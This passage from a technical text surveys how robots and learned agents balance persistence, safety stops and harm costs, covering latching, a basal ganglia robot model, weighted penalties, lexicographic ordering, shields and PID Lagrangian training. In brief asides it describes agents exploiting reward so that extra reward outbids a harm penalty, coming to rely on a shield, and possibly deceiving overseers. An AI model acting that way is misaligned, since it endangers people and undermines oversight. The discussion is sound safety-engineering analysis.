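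Her answer is *flexible latching*. The agent clears the latch and compares its needs again from the start when an outside event interrupts an activity, or when it has failed to make progress for some time. In a simulation, she measured how much time agents had left for low-priority activities after meeting their basic needs. Latched agents always did better than agents without latches. Interruptions removed much of the advantage of strict latches, and flexible latches reduced that loss. Rohlfshagen and Bryson's *Flexible Latching* presents the method as a way to balance responsiveness and persistence in machines such as domestic robots.

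The delivery robot could use a flexible latch at the dock. If another robot needs the charger when the delivery robot's battery has reached 70 per cent, a strict latch would send the delivery robot across town to another dock for the last ten percentage points. A flexible latch would let it go back to its parcels, because 70 per cent is well above the level at which it would have started charging.

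### A central switch with its own persistence

A latch has to be set separately for each drive. If a central switch chooses between activities, the designer can build in persistence once for all of them. Redgrave and colleagues had proposed that the basal ganglia are such a switch, and Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) tested the idea in *A robot model of the basal ganglia* by using a computer model of these structures to control a real robot.

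*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, lists what a good switch should do. It should select the action with the highest *salience*, meaning the strongest support from the animal's needs and surroundings. It should pass that action to the muscles or motors in full and keep the others from interfering. It should decide quickly between actions with similar salience, and let the winning action stay in control at a lower salience than it needed to take control.

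The last two requirements conflict if taken literally, because an agent that always switched to an activity with a slight edge would have no persistence. They are compatible if persistence determines when the agent switches, and the switch is then fast and complete.

The model does this with brakes. The real basal ganglia send out a constant inhibitory signal that holds movements back, and in the model each action has its own brake of this kind. When an action's salience rises, its brake comes off and the brakes on the others tighten. The share of an action's commands that reaches the motors is

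1 − brake ÷ 0.169

kept between 0 and 1, where 0.169 is the level of the brake when nothing is going on. With the brake at half that level, the wheels turn at half the intended speed. Releasing the brake also lets a signal travel back through the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, to strengthen the action's own input. The persistence in this model is therefore a form of positive feedback, as in Houston and Sumida's.

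The robot was 6 centimetres wide and operated in a walled square 55 centimetres on each side. Its task imitated the behaviour of a hungry rat, which keeps to the walls of an unfamiliar box at first and later fetches food to eat in a corner. Small cylinders stood in for food. The robot could search for a cylinder, pick one up, look for a wall, follow a wall, or put a cylinder down in a lit corner. Simulated fear declined over time, while simulated hunger rose until the robot delivered a cylinder.

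Over five trials of five minutes, one action had full control and the rest had none on 84 per cent of time-steps. On most of the others, an action had only partial control or the robot was idle. On 10.1 per cent of time-steps, the robot continued an action even though another had a higher salience, so a winner-take-all arbiter would have switched.

This general persistence was not enough for picking up a cylinder. The robot has to back away to make room for its arm, and then it can no longer see the cylinder. With hunger at 0.5 and no fear, the salience of picking up falls from 0.70 to 0.28 at that point, while the salience of searching rises from about 0.23 to 0.47. With only these saliences to guide it, the robot would abandon the manoeuvre halfway and start searching again. The designers therefore added a *busy signal*, a bonus of 0.78 that lasts while the manoeuvre is under way. A delivery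 robot would need something similar while it lowers a parcel onto a doorstep.

Prescott and colleagues then added 0.4 to the salience of every action. The robot began switching back and forth between searching and picking up, with about fourteen bouts of each in two minutes, and never delivered a cylinder in five trials. A winner-take-all arbiter would not have been affected, because the actions' ranking stayed the same. In this robot, though, when several actions have a high salience, more than one brake can come partly off, which weakens the feedback that sustains the winner. A delivery robot with such a switch would be most likely to dither when its battery was low and its parcels were late. Its designers could guard against this by rescaling all the saliences whenever their total gets too high.

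### Too little dopamine and too much

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that affects how readily the basal ganglia release their brakes. In the model, a dopamine level of 0.2 multiplies the input to the brake-releasing pathway by 1.2 and the input to an opposing pathway by 0.8. Prescott and colleagues ran the robot at 18 levels between 0.03 and 0.46.

At levels between 0.20 and 0.28, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials, first keeping to the walls and then fetching a cylinder. At lower levels, the brake on the winning action often came only partly off, which slowed the robot down, and at 0.03 it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per two-minute trial. At high levels, the brakes on losing actions also came partly off, so commands from two actions mixed. The robot then had trouble grasping cylinders and following walls, and at 0.46 it failed every time.

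Persistence was greatest at intermediate dopamine levels and fell at lower and higher levels. With too little dopamine, the feedback that sustains an action was weak, and the robot tended to abandon actions early. With too much, the feedback weakened when the robot selected several actions at once, and the mixed commands reduced persistence further. For example, because the robot's sensors were short-range, a slight pull towards the open floor could make it lose the wall it was following. It then had little reason to keep following the wall, so it switched to another activity.

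The researchers checked this second effect with a filter that let only the winning action's commands reach the motors. At high dopamine levels, the robot with the filter followed the wall for longer, switching to looking for food after 45 seconds on average instead of 32. At the two highest levels at which it could still complete the task, it needed about 9 bouts with the filter and 21 without, when the minimum was 7. Much of the dithering therefore came from how the robot combined commands, and changing the drives would not have fixed that part.

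At a dopamine level of 0.12, the robot failed to raise its arm after a pick-up in four trials out of five. It then mistook the lowered arm for an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended. The circling began because the robot stopped an action too soon, although an observer would probably call it lock-out, which is the opposite failure.

The urgency of the action also mattered. At 0.15, the successful runs were those where the robot found a cylinder later, when it was hungrier and picking up had a higher salience. At 0.40 and 0.43, the successful runs were those where it found one earlier. A designer who tunes persistence on a robot with moderate needs could therefore get a different result when its needs are extreme.

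### Interrupts

These mechanisms may delay a meal or a delivery, but they must not delay a safety stop. At its most persistent, the basal ganglia model kept its current action until a rival had 1.76 times that action's salience. Suppose that a robot's driving has a salience of 0.5, and that the salience of stopping rises evenly from 0 when a person is ten metres away to 1 at contact. Without persistence, the robot would stop when the person was five metres away. With it, stopping would need a salience of 0.88, so the robot would not stop until the person was 1.2 metres away.

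Raising the salience of stopping would help, but it is better to keep the stop out of the competition between actions, as with other limits on harm. The basal ganglia model makes this convenient because stopping isn't one of the competing actions. When every brake is on, the motor command is zero and the robot freezes. An emergency signal could therefore put on all the brakes directly, without having to compete with anything. Neuroscientists have suggested that people cancel a movement in a similar way, through the subthalamic nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia that tightens the brakes on all actions together.

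The robot also has to notice the danger in time. In the planning system that Bryson describes, an agent rechecks its top-level goals many times a second, and otherwise looks only at the part of the plan it is carrying out. An animal that is eating can therefore flee at once, but it doesn't reconsider every detail of its meal on each cycle. Bryson puts a goal at the top level if the agent must be able to switch to it even when that ruins what it is doing. The agent can check different goals at different rates. One of her robots read its sensors seven times a second but considered mentioning its low battery only once every two minutes.

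Checking its sensors seven times a second may be too slow for a robot on a pavement. At 1.5 metres a second, about walking pace, the robot travels 21 centimetres between checks. If it waits for three readings to agree before it stops, so that a blown leaf doesn't halt it, it travels 64 centimetres before it starts to brake. Engineers can accept that delay only if they include it in the stopping distance and set the speed near people accordingly. If false alarms are still frequent, improving the sensors is better than making the robot less responsive to them.

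Persistence is useful once the robot has stopped. A robot that sets off as soon as a gap opens will repeatedly jerk forward and halt at the edge of a crowd, so it should wait until the way has been clear for, say, two seconds. But in some places it should not wait indefinitely. A robot that has halted halfway across a road is in danger and endangers others, so it needs a slow, careful way to finish crossing.

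A stop must also override any busy signal. If a child runs up while the robot is lowering a parcel, the arm has to halt as well as the wheels. The robot then needs a routine for recovering from the interrupted action, or it may end up circling with its arm down, as Prescott's robot did.

After a long stop, the latches set before it may be out of date. Ten minutes in front of a school could bring the battery down to its minimum or make a delivery too late to be worth completing, so the robot should compare its needs again before it moves off. After a two-second stop, little has changed, and the robot can carry on.

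## Building harm avoidance into a learned agent

An engineer who writes an arbiter by hand can connect the emergency stop directly to the brakes. A learned agent has no such connection unless somebody adds one, and its behaviour depends on the objective it was trained to maximise. The engineer therefore has to decide how to account for harm in that objective, or check the agent's actions from outside.

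Let *R* be the task reward that a policy collects on average over an episode, such as one day of deliveries, and *C* its average cost, such as the number of times it bumps into someone. There are four common ways to join them:

| Method | What the engineer asks for |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The largest value of *R* − *w* × *C* |
| Constrained Markov decision process | The largest *R* for which *C* ≤ *d* |
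| Lexicographic ordering | The smallest *C*, and then the largest *R* among the policies that achieve it |
| Shield | The largest *R*, with a safe action substituted whenever the agent chooses a forbidden one |

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a learning problem, consisting of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The constrained version adds a limit on cost. A lexicographic ordering can have a safety threshold, so that all policies that meet it count as equally safe.

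### A price that reward can outbid

A weighted sum turns several objectives into one number, so an engineer can use it with any standard training method. It works best when the objectives share a unit, such as money, but they usually don't, as Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Weighted sums are still common. According to Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, most methods that steer a trained language model towards several goals merge them with fixed weights or a single combined reward.

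A fixed penalty for harm can stop working as the agent finds better plans. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points per parcel and loses 1,000 per collision. Its careful route delivers 20 parcels a day with a 0.001 chance of a collision, for an expected score of 200 − 1 = 199. A route through a crowded schoolyard delivers 30 parcels with a 0.2 chance of a collision, for an expected score of 300 − 200 = 100. The robot learns to take the careful route and looks safe in tests.

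With more training, it finds a faster way through the same crowd. It can now deliver 45 parcels at the same risk, which is worth 450 − 200 = 250, so it switches to the schoolyard. The price of a collision is the same as before, but the reward has outbid it. In general, the agent accepts extra harm whenever

extra reward > *w* × extra cost

Here the penalty per unit of *C* would have to be above 250 ÷ 0.199, or about 1,256. The engineer could not have worked this out in advance, because the calculation depends on a plan that nobody had thought of. A limit of *C* ≤ 0.01 would have ruled out both schoolyard routes, however many parcels they delivered.

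A huge penalty for collisions doesn't solve the problem. If each collision loses a million points, even the careful route carries an expected penalty of 1,000 points and earns 200, so the robot stays at its dock.

A ceiling on the reward helps. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training for AI search agents that adds a bonus for finding useful documents to the score for the final answer. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus is multiplied by a quarter before it is added, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But the bonus can outweigh smaller differences between answers. An answer that scores 0.5 with a full bonus gets 0.75, and beats an answer that scores 0.7 with no bonus. Similarly, if the robot could never earn more than 500 points a day, a penalty of 501 would outweigh anything it could gain that day from an action certain to cause a collision.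 But a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision would lower its expected score by only about 5 points, the value of half a parcel.

A weighted sum can work well when the goal is to improve safety rather than enforce it as a hard limit. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) used an AI system to search for better harnesses, the programs that write a language model's prompts and process its answers. They ranked candidates by accuracy plus safety, minus a small penalty for the amount of text processed. The safety score gave equal weight to refusing unsafe requests and complying with harmless ones. The resulting harnesses scored 0.781 on safety, compared with 0.569 for a similar system that optimized only for accuracy.

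They also tried working in stages, first raising accuracy subject to safety and then cutting the amount of text. Using a single combined score worked better, averaging 0.611 against 0.584, and used less text. They attribute this to the first stage fixing the program's structure before the second could look for ways to cut text. Handling objectives strictly in order can therefore give worse results. But under their formula, a harness that gained two points of accuracy and lost one of safety would rank higher, which is hard to accept if the lost point represents injured pedestrians.

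### Three policies and a threshold

Even an engineer who knows every available policy may be unable to find weights that select the one she wants. Suppose that there are three policies, with these scores for task and safety:

| Policy | Task | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |

If the task has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the reckless policy scores 10*w*, the moderate one 4 and the timid one 10 − 10*w*. The moderate policy beats the reckless one only if *w* is below 0.4, and beats the timid one only if *w* is above 0.6, so no value of *w* makes it the best of the three.

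On a graph of task score against safety score, the moderate policy lies below the straight line joining the extremes. No policy in the table beats it on both scores, so it is a legitimate compromise, but no weighted sum selects it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a well-known limitation of linear weights.

A safety threshold makes it easy to select the moderate policy. Requiring a safety score of at least 4 rules out the reckless policy, and the moderate policy scores 4 on the task while the timid one scores 0.

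### Safe on average

The threshold has a loophole, however, if it applies only to averages. Suppose that each morning the robot chooses at random, acting recklessly on 60 per cent of days and timidly on the other 40. Its average scores are

task: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

safety: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

This mixture meets the threshold and beats the moderate policy on the task by 6 to 4. A constrained Markov decision process limits expected cost, so the mixture is the better solution under that formulation. But the robot has no safety on three days out of five, and its caution on the other two does not protect the pedestrians it meets on those three.

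Training can produce such a mixture because a policy may assign probabilities to actions instead of always choosing the same one. An evaluator who looks only at the average cost would not notice the mixture, so she should plot the cost of each episode and look for two clusters.

One remedy is to limit conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst episodes, say the worst tenth. The mixture fails because it scores 0 on safety in its worst tenth, while the moderate policy passes if it scores 4 every day. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier methods that impose such limits.

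The engineer could also give each episode its own budget and let the robot see how much is left. Otherwise the robot can't tell a day with two near misses so far from a day with none. But a robot that reaches the evening with its budget unused has no reason to be careful for the rest of the day.

Limiting average harm is appropriate when harm accumulates and evens out, as with tyre wear or the noise a fleet makes over a month.

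### Whether one number is enough

These examples bear on a dispute about whether a single reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel trying to minimise hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals, so one simple goal in a complicated world requires perception, memory and social skill. Silver and colleagues note that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They regard methods for several objectives as specialised, and argue that a solution to the general problem would cover the special cases too.

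Vamplew and colleagues see methods that handle a list of rewards as the general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They also argue that no weighting of the rewards can achieve some trade-offs, and that a single number cannot represent a lexicographic ordering.

Vamplew and colleagues also think that maximising one reward is dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects, and suggest it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues think this sounds much like the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

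The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Silver and colleagues mainly want to explain where abilities come from, and they distinguish their proposal from the older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that rewards can represent all goals. Vamplew and colleagues agree that one reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge and imitate. But a robot that maximised a single reward could develop every ability on Silver's list and still run people over.

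A reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot represent every goal. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such a reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if the ranking is equivalent to one based on a weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexicographic orderings and limits on average cost.

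But they also show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. An engineer could make the moderate policy optimal by rewarding the robot for each action that policy would take. This counts in favour of a single reward, but she would have to know the policy already. Training also rarely reaches the optimum in a complicated world, so the reward needs to rank imperfect policies sensibly, which it doesn't do well.

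Defenders of a single reward can reply that the goal is flawed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which assumptions about preferences make the reward hypothesis true, and shows that limits on average cost can violate two of them. One is *independence*, which requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when a coin toss might replace both with the same third option.

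The three policies show how this goes wrong. When average safety must be at least 4, the moderate policy beats the reckless one. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot follows the chosen policy or the timid one, the moderate choice averages 2 for the task and 7 for safety, and the reckless choice averages 5 for each. Both meet the safety limit, so the reckless choice now wins.

This looks like a defect when the limit protects people, since the coin toss doesn't make a reckless day safer. The averaging causes it, not the use of more than one objective. Ranking policies first by how low their chance of an unsafe day is, and only then by task performance, puts the moderate policy ahead with or without the coin toss.

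That ranking does violate the second assumption, *continuity*, which requires that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, be worth taking for something better. Many people would accept this about a bruised ankle, but some would reject it about a death. A robot that strictly followed the ranking would refuse even the slightest additional risk for any number of parcels. In practice, an engineer has to decide what level of risk is negligible, which reintroduces some form of threshold.

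Vamplew and colleagues add a practical argument for keeping an agent's objectives separate, which doesn't depend on any theorem. After an accident, engineers can see which objective the agent sacrificed and change the priorities without starting again. The agent can also notice when it doesn't know which trade-off people would want, and ask them or shut down. They admit that this would not guarantee control over an agent far more capable than people, which might deceive its overseers. Keeping objectives separate is good advice whichever side is right, and it is compatible with a weighted sum. Mukherjee and Tanjim, for example, ranked harnesses by one number but let the system that wrote them read all three scores.

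### Ranking the objectives

Skalse and colleagues developed several training methods for lexicographic orderings. The agent learns a separate estimate of each action's long-run value for each objective. In each state, it keeps only the actions that are best for the first objective, then the best of those for the second, and so on.

A lexicographic agent finds the safest achievable behaviour without the engineer having to specify how safe that is. To set a constraint, such as a limit of one collision per thousand days, she needs some idea of whether it is achievable. If the limit is too strict, no policy can meet it, and if it is too loose, the agent uses the whole allowance even when it could easily have been safer.

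It may then have very little freedom left. Two routes hardly ever have exactly the same risk, so the second objective would almost never matter. The methods therefore include a tolerance, and treat actions as equally safe if their values differ by less than that. Skalse and colleagues prove that, after enough learning, the total loss on the first objective is at most

tolerance ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ discounts the future, as before. With a tolerance of 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the loss can be as large as 1. If each collision counts as −1, a hundredth of a collision per decision can add up to a whole one. The proof also concerns only the policy that the agent ends up with, and gives no guarantee of safety while it is still learning.

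Tercan and Prabhu study thresholds instead of tolerances. In their example of a journey, "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route" is a tolerance, and "within 30 minutes" is a threshold. To compare two policies, one first lowers any score above its threshold to that threshold. With a safety threshold of 4, safety scores of 4 and 10 both count as 4, so the choice between the policies depends on task performance.

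Thresholds are a problem for methods that learn the value of actions, because such methods normally evaluate an action only by what follows it. Suppose the robot has 30 minutes to deliver a parcel and reaches a junction where the quiet street takes 15 minutes and the busy one takes 5. It can take the quiet street if it has used 10 minutes so far, but has to take the busy one if it has used 20. An agent that sees only its position can't distinguish these cases, so it can't learn the right choice. Tercan and Prabhu found that earlier methods of this kind often performed very poorly for such reasons, and turned to methods that adjust the policy directly.

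### Steering around an obstacle

*LPPG-RL*, presented by Qiu, Wang and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes a method of this second kind. Its introductory example is a car changing lanes, which should put avoiding collisions first, keeping to its lane second and regulating its speed third. The experiments use a much simpler task, in which an agent moves around a flat map.

For each objective, the method calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's settings to improve that objective fastest. It then looks for the change closest to the lowest-ranked objective's gradient that doesn't make any higher-ranked objective worse. Suppose a delivery robot's policy has two settings. Raising the first makes the robot safer, so the safety gradient is (1, 0). The fastest way to speed up deliveries is to lower the first and raise the second by equal amounts, so the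 speed gradient is (−1, 1). The method applies (0, 1), which keeps the part of the speed improvement that doesn't reduce safety.

If no useful change satisfies every objective, the method drops the lowest-ranked one and tries again. It also devotes a random share of its updates to only the top one, two or three objectives, so the agent keeps practising the important ones.

In the first test, the agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. These are average scores over ten training runs, where 0 is a perfect score for avoiding the obstacle:

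| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Qiu and colleagues, without extra practice | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| Qiu and colleagues, full method | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method kept the agent out of the obstacle, but its agent scored much lower on the goal. The other three methods also ranked avoiding the obstacle above the goal, but their agents concentrated on the goal early in training and got stuck in that habit. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an agent has learned a ranking just because its engineers specified one.

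This was even clearer in a second test with two goals. Without the extra practice, the agent scored 199 on the more important goal and 604 on the less important one. With it, the agent scored 587 and 459. When the researchers swapped the priorities, the agent again did better on the goal that ranked higher.

By a strict lexicographic comparison, the full method lost the first test because it scored 98 rather than 100 on the top objective, and lower objectives should not count. Qiu and colleagues attribute the two-point gap to remaining randomness in the agent's actions and treat the objective as met. This is sensible, but it amounts to using a threshold. Their method also shares the drawback of Brooks's fixed layers, since its order of priority never changes.

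### Harmlessness before helpfulness

Developers of language models have a similar problem when a user asks about self-harm or a medical emergency. The answer must not make things worse, but a bare refusal doesn't help. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, AAAI 2026) ranks harmlessness above helpfulness and has the model train itself accordingly.

The model writes several answers to each question, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved answer. The method discards questions whose scores look unreliable. It pairs the remaining answers and selects the more harmless one in each pair, or the more helpful one if they are equally harmless. Training then makes the selected answers more likely.

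Huang and colleagues tested two small models and had GPT-4o score them, where higher is better. On the main set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9.62 to 9.90 for harmlessness and from 5.23 to 7.14 for helpfulness. Mistral 7B rose from 8.83 to 9.76 for harmlessness and from 7.53 to 8.39 for helpfulness. Both models became more helpful even though harmlessness was ranked first.

A weighted approach, which blended one model trained for harmlessness with another trained for helpfulness, did less well. With weights of nine to one, it matched the 9.90 for harmlessness but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking rather than weighting, because Huang and colleagues' method also has the model improve its own answers.

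The trained Llama model had mixed results on unfamiliar questions. On a second set of questions, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores both rose. On a third set, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. A strict ranking that puts harmlessness first permits that trade, and would permit a much larger loss of helpfulness.

The method is also less strictly lexicographic than its description suggests. A pair of answers gets more weight in training the more their total scores differ. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 6. The first ranks higher, but both total 14, so the pair has no weight. Training therefore has the least effect when one answer's advantage in harmlessness equals the other's advantage in helpfulness, even though a ranking is meant to settle such conflicts.

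Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing a winner. A variant with a different training formula scored 9.96 for harmlessness and 5.80 for helpfulness. Under the stated ranking, it should beat the main version, which scored 9.90 and 7.14. Most people would probably prefer the main version, since a difference of 0.06 points from an AI judge may mean nothing. For overall comparisons with other methods, they used a weighted average that counted harmlessness 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. The main version has a higher average than the variant until the weight on harmlessness reaches about 22.

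### Blocking actions from outside

A shield leaves the training objective alone and checks each action just before the agent carries it out:

action = the agent's choice if it is permitted, otherwise a safe substitute

A shield blocks unsafe actions regardless of how much reward they would bring. It also works from the start of training, when a lexicographic agent is still learning what is dangerous. Engineers can test the shield separately, which is much easier than testing a network with millions of parameters.

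It can block only what it can predict, though, and it has to look further ahead than the next movement. Suppose that the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre a second every second. It needs

1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres

to stop. A shield that only checks whether the next 20 centimetres are clear would let it drive at full speed until a collision was unavoidable. The shield has to permit an action only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards.

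"Always be able to stop" is a requirement about what the agent could do, even if it never stops. Skalse and Abate call such requirements *modal*, and give the example of always being able to return to the start. They prove that an ordinary reward usually can't express them. A shield can express them if it has a good enough model of the robot and its surroundings.

Mukherjee and Tanjim's system includes a check that works like a shield. Before running any program the AI has written, the system scans the code for forbidden operations, such as opening files or connecting to a network, and rejects the program if it finds one. For mathematics problems, the researchers had to allow some operations that are forbidden elsewhere, because the programs needed them to evaluate formulas. Since the scan only looks for listed operations, it may miss harmful code that looks innocent, so they also run each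 program in a restricted environment with limits on time and on the number of calls to the model.

An agent trained behind a shield may come to depend on it. If the shield always brakes for pedestrians, the robot loses nothing by driving straight at them, and it will do so when the shield's sensor fails. To prevent this, engineers can penalize the agent each time the shield steps in. Evaluators can also count the interventions, since frequent ones show that the agent has not learned to avoid people itself.

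### When no action satisfies every limit

The robot is halfway across a road when a crowd gathers on the far pavement. It has four limits, in order of importance: never touch a person at more than walking pace, don't stay on the road longer than ten seconds, keep one metre from people, and use only manoeuvres from training. It can't leave the road without passing within a metre of someone.

When no policy can meet all the limits, a plain constrained Markov decision process has no solution and provides no rule for choosing which limit to break. Many training methods enforce a limit with a penalty that rises for as long as the agent exceeds it, and in this case the penalty would keep rising.

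When an agent cannot satisfy its only limit, the natural rule is to get as close to it as possible and ignore the task. Skalse and Abate include this rule in their definition of a constrained objective. With several limits, the agent could satisfy as many as possible, but this treats them all as equally important. Staying in the road, which breaks only the ten-second limit, would then count as no worse than leaving at a crawl, which breaks the less important one-metre limit. Tercan and Prabhu describe an earlier method that ignores the most badly violated limit until the rest can be satisfied. They reject it because the ignored limit may be the most important one.

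They also describe how to respect the order by finding the longest run of limits, starting from the top, that the agent can satisfy together. Engineers check the first limit alone, then the first two, and so on until no policy meets them all. The robot can meet the first two limits but not the first three, so it leaves the road at a crawl and passes close to people. The third limit still matters because, under a thresholded ordering, a gap of 80 centimetres is better than one of 50. The robot should therefore take the widest gap available and use the fourth limit only to break ties.

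This gives a definite answer, but the answer is only as good as the order the engineers wrote down before they knew about the crowd. Vamplew and colleagues would have the agent hand such a decision to a person or shut down safely. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could stop the line and call someone. But if the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has to act before anyone can respond, then report what it did for people to review.

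Shutting down can also be unsafe, especially halfway across a road. A shield therefore needs a second substitute action for places where stopping is dangerous, and engineers should test it in situations where every option breaks some limit. They should also find out how the robot got into such a situation. The robot in the road could have avoided the conflict by waiting to cross until the far pavement was clear.

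## Keeping the price of a violation stable during training

To train an agent to keep its average cost within a limit, engineers usually put a price on cost, raising the price while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent stays under. This price is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. In each round of training, the agent learns to maximise reward − λ × cost. Unlike a fixed penalty, λ keeps rising until the agent gains nothing by exceeding the limit.

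The price is hard to keep stable because it and the agent's behaviour respond to each other with a delay. The agent takes too many risks while the price is low, and by the time it has become careful, the price may be high enough to make it too cautious.

### How the price overshoots

The standard update is

new λ = max(0, old λ + *K* × (measured cost − limit))

where *K* is a step size. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 20 near misses per thousand deliveries, and *K* is 0.1. Between one round and the next, the attraction of faster routes adds 10 near misses, and each unit of price removes 10. A price of 1 would therefore hold the cost steady. Training starts with the cost at 20 and the price at zero:

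| Round | Cost, standard update | Price set afterwards | Cost, with a proportional term | Price set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 17.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 16.3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 19.4 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 21.6 | 1.05 |

Under the standard update, the price reaches its correct value of 1 after round 2. But the cost is still 30 in round 3, so the price keeps rising. By the time the cost returns to 20, the price is 2, and the robot becomes needlessly cautious. The price then falls to zero, and the cycle repeats from round 7.

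*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as a familiar fault in control engineering. The standard update is *integral control*, which responds to the total of all past errors. A cruise control built this way would still be accelerating hard when the car reached its target speed, because the total would still include the errors from when the car was going too slowly.

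The price rises while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks when the cost has fallen back to the limit. In the table, the price peaks about one and a half rounds after the cost does, which is a quarter of the six-round cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag while training a simulated four-legged robot.

If the excess is the cost minus the limit, and *b* is the effect of one unit of price on the cost, the example follows roughly

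acceleration of cost = −*b* × *K* × excess

which is the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. Real training usually has some friction, but often not enough to stop the bouncing quickly.

### Adding friction and foresight

Stooke and colleagues replaced the standard update with a *PID* controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, *P* × excess + *I* × accumulated excess + *D* × latest rise in cost)

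With *P* and *D* at zero, this is essentially the standard update, and *I* does the job of *K*.

The proportional term depends on the present excess, so it starts to lower the price as soon as the cost starts to fall. In the right-hand side of the table, where *P* = 0.05 and *I* = 0.1, the swings die away. The proportional term adds −*b* × *P* × (speed of cost) to the spring equation, which is friction.

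The proportional term *P* can't replace the integral term. With *P* alone, the price would be zero whenever the cost was at the limit, so only a lasting violation could keep the price above zero. The example would settle at a cost of 40, because it takes an excess of 20 to produce a price of 1.

The derivative term can raise the price before any violation. Suppose the cost rises from 12 to 18, still under the limit of 20, with *P* and *D* both 0.05 and no accumulated excess. The price is then 0.05 × (−2) + 0.05 × 6 = 0.2, while the standard update would leave it at zero. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it never discourages the agent from becoming safer. Because measured costs are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smoothed them and compared each with the cost fifteen rounds earlier.

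### The 2020 experiments

They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot travels to one goal after another and incurs a cost for touching hazards. The four main tasks ranged from steering a simple point, with a cost limit of 25 per episode, to walking a twelve-jointed "Doggo" to the correct button, with a limit of 200. The baseline was the same learning algorithm with the standard update. For each task, they tried a wide range of *I* values, with *P* at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They scored each run by its total excess cost over training.

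The baseline oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. Adding the proportional term reduced the total excess in all four tasks as long as *I* was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated.

Making *I* larger also shrank the swings, but the agent then earned less reward. On the Doggo button task, an *I* of 0.1 made the price swing between extremes, so in some rounds the agent learned almost nothing about its task. An *I* of 0.001 with a proportional term kept the price fairly steady, so the agent could learn its task and the constraint at the same time.

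One test of the derivative term raised the limit from 10 to 35 during training on the point-robot task. The term made the cost climb more gradually and overshoot less, which would help an operator who wants time to intervene.

The right price also depends on the scale of the reward. If the delivery company raises the value of a parcel from 10 points to 100, the price of a near miss has to rise tenfold too. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's, and learning was then nearly the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

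### Later doubts

These results set a new standard on Safety Gym in 2020, but *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, still saw oscillations with PID. They point out that the accumulated excess grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. An excess of 10 that lasts thirty rounds adds up to 300, and the robot then has to be overly cautious for a long time to bring the sum back down. They replaced the sum with a weighted average, which could not exceed 10 in this example.

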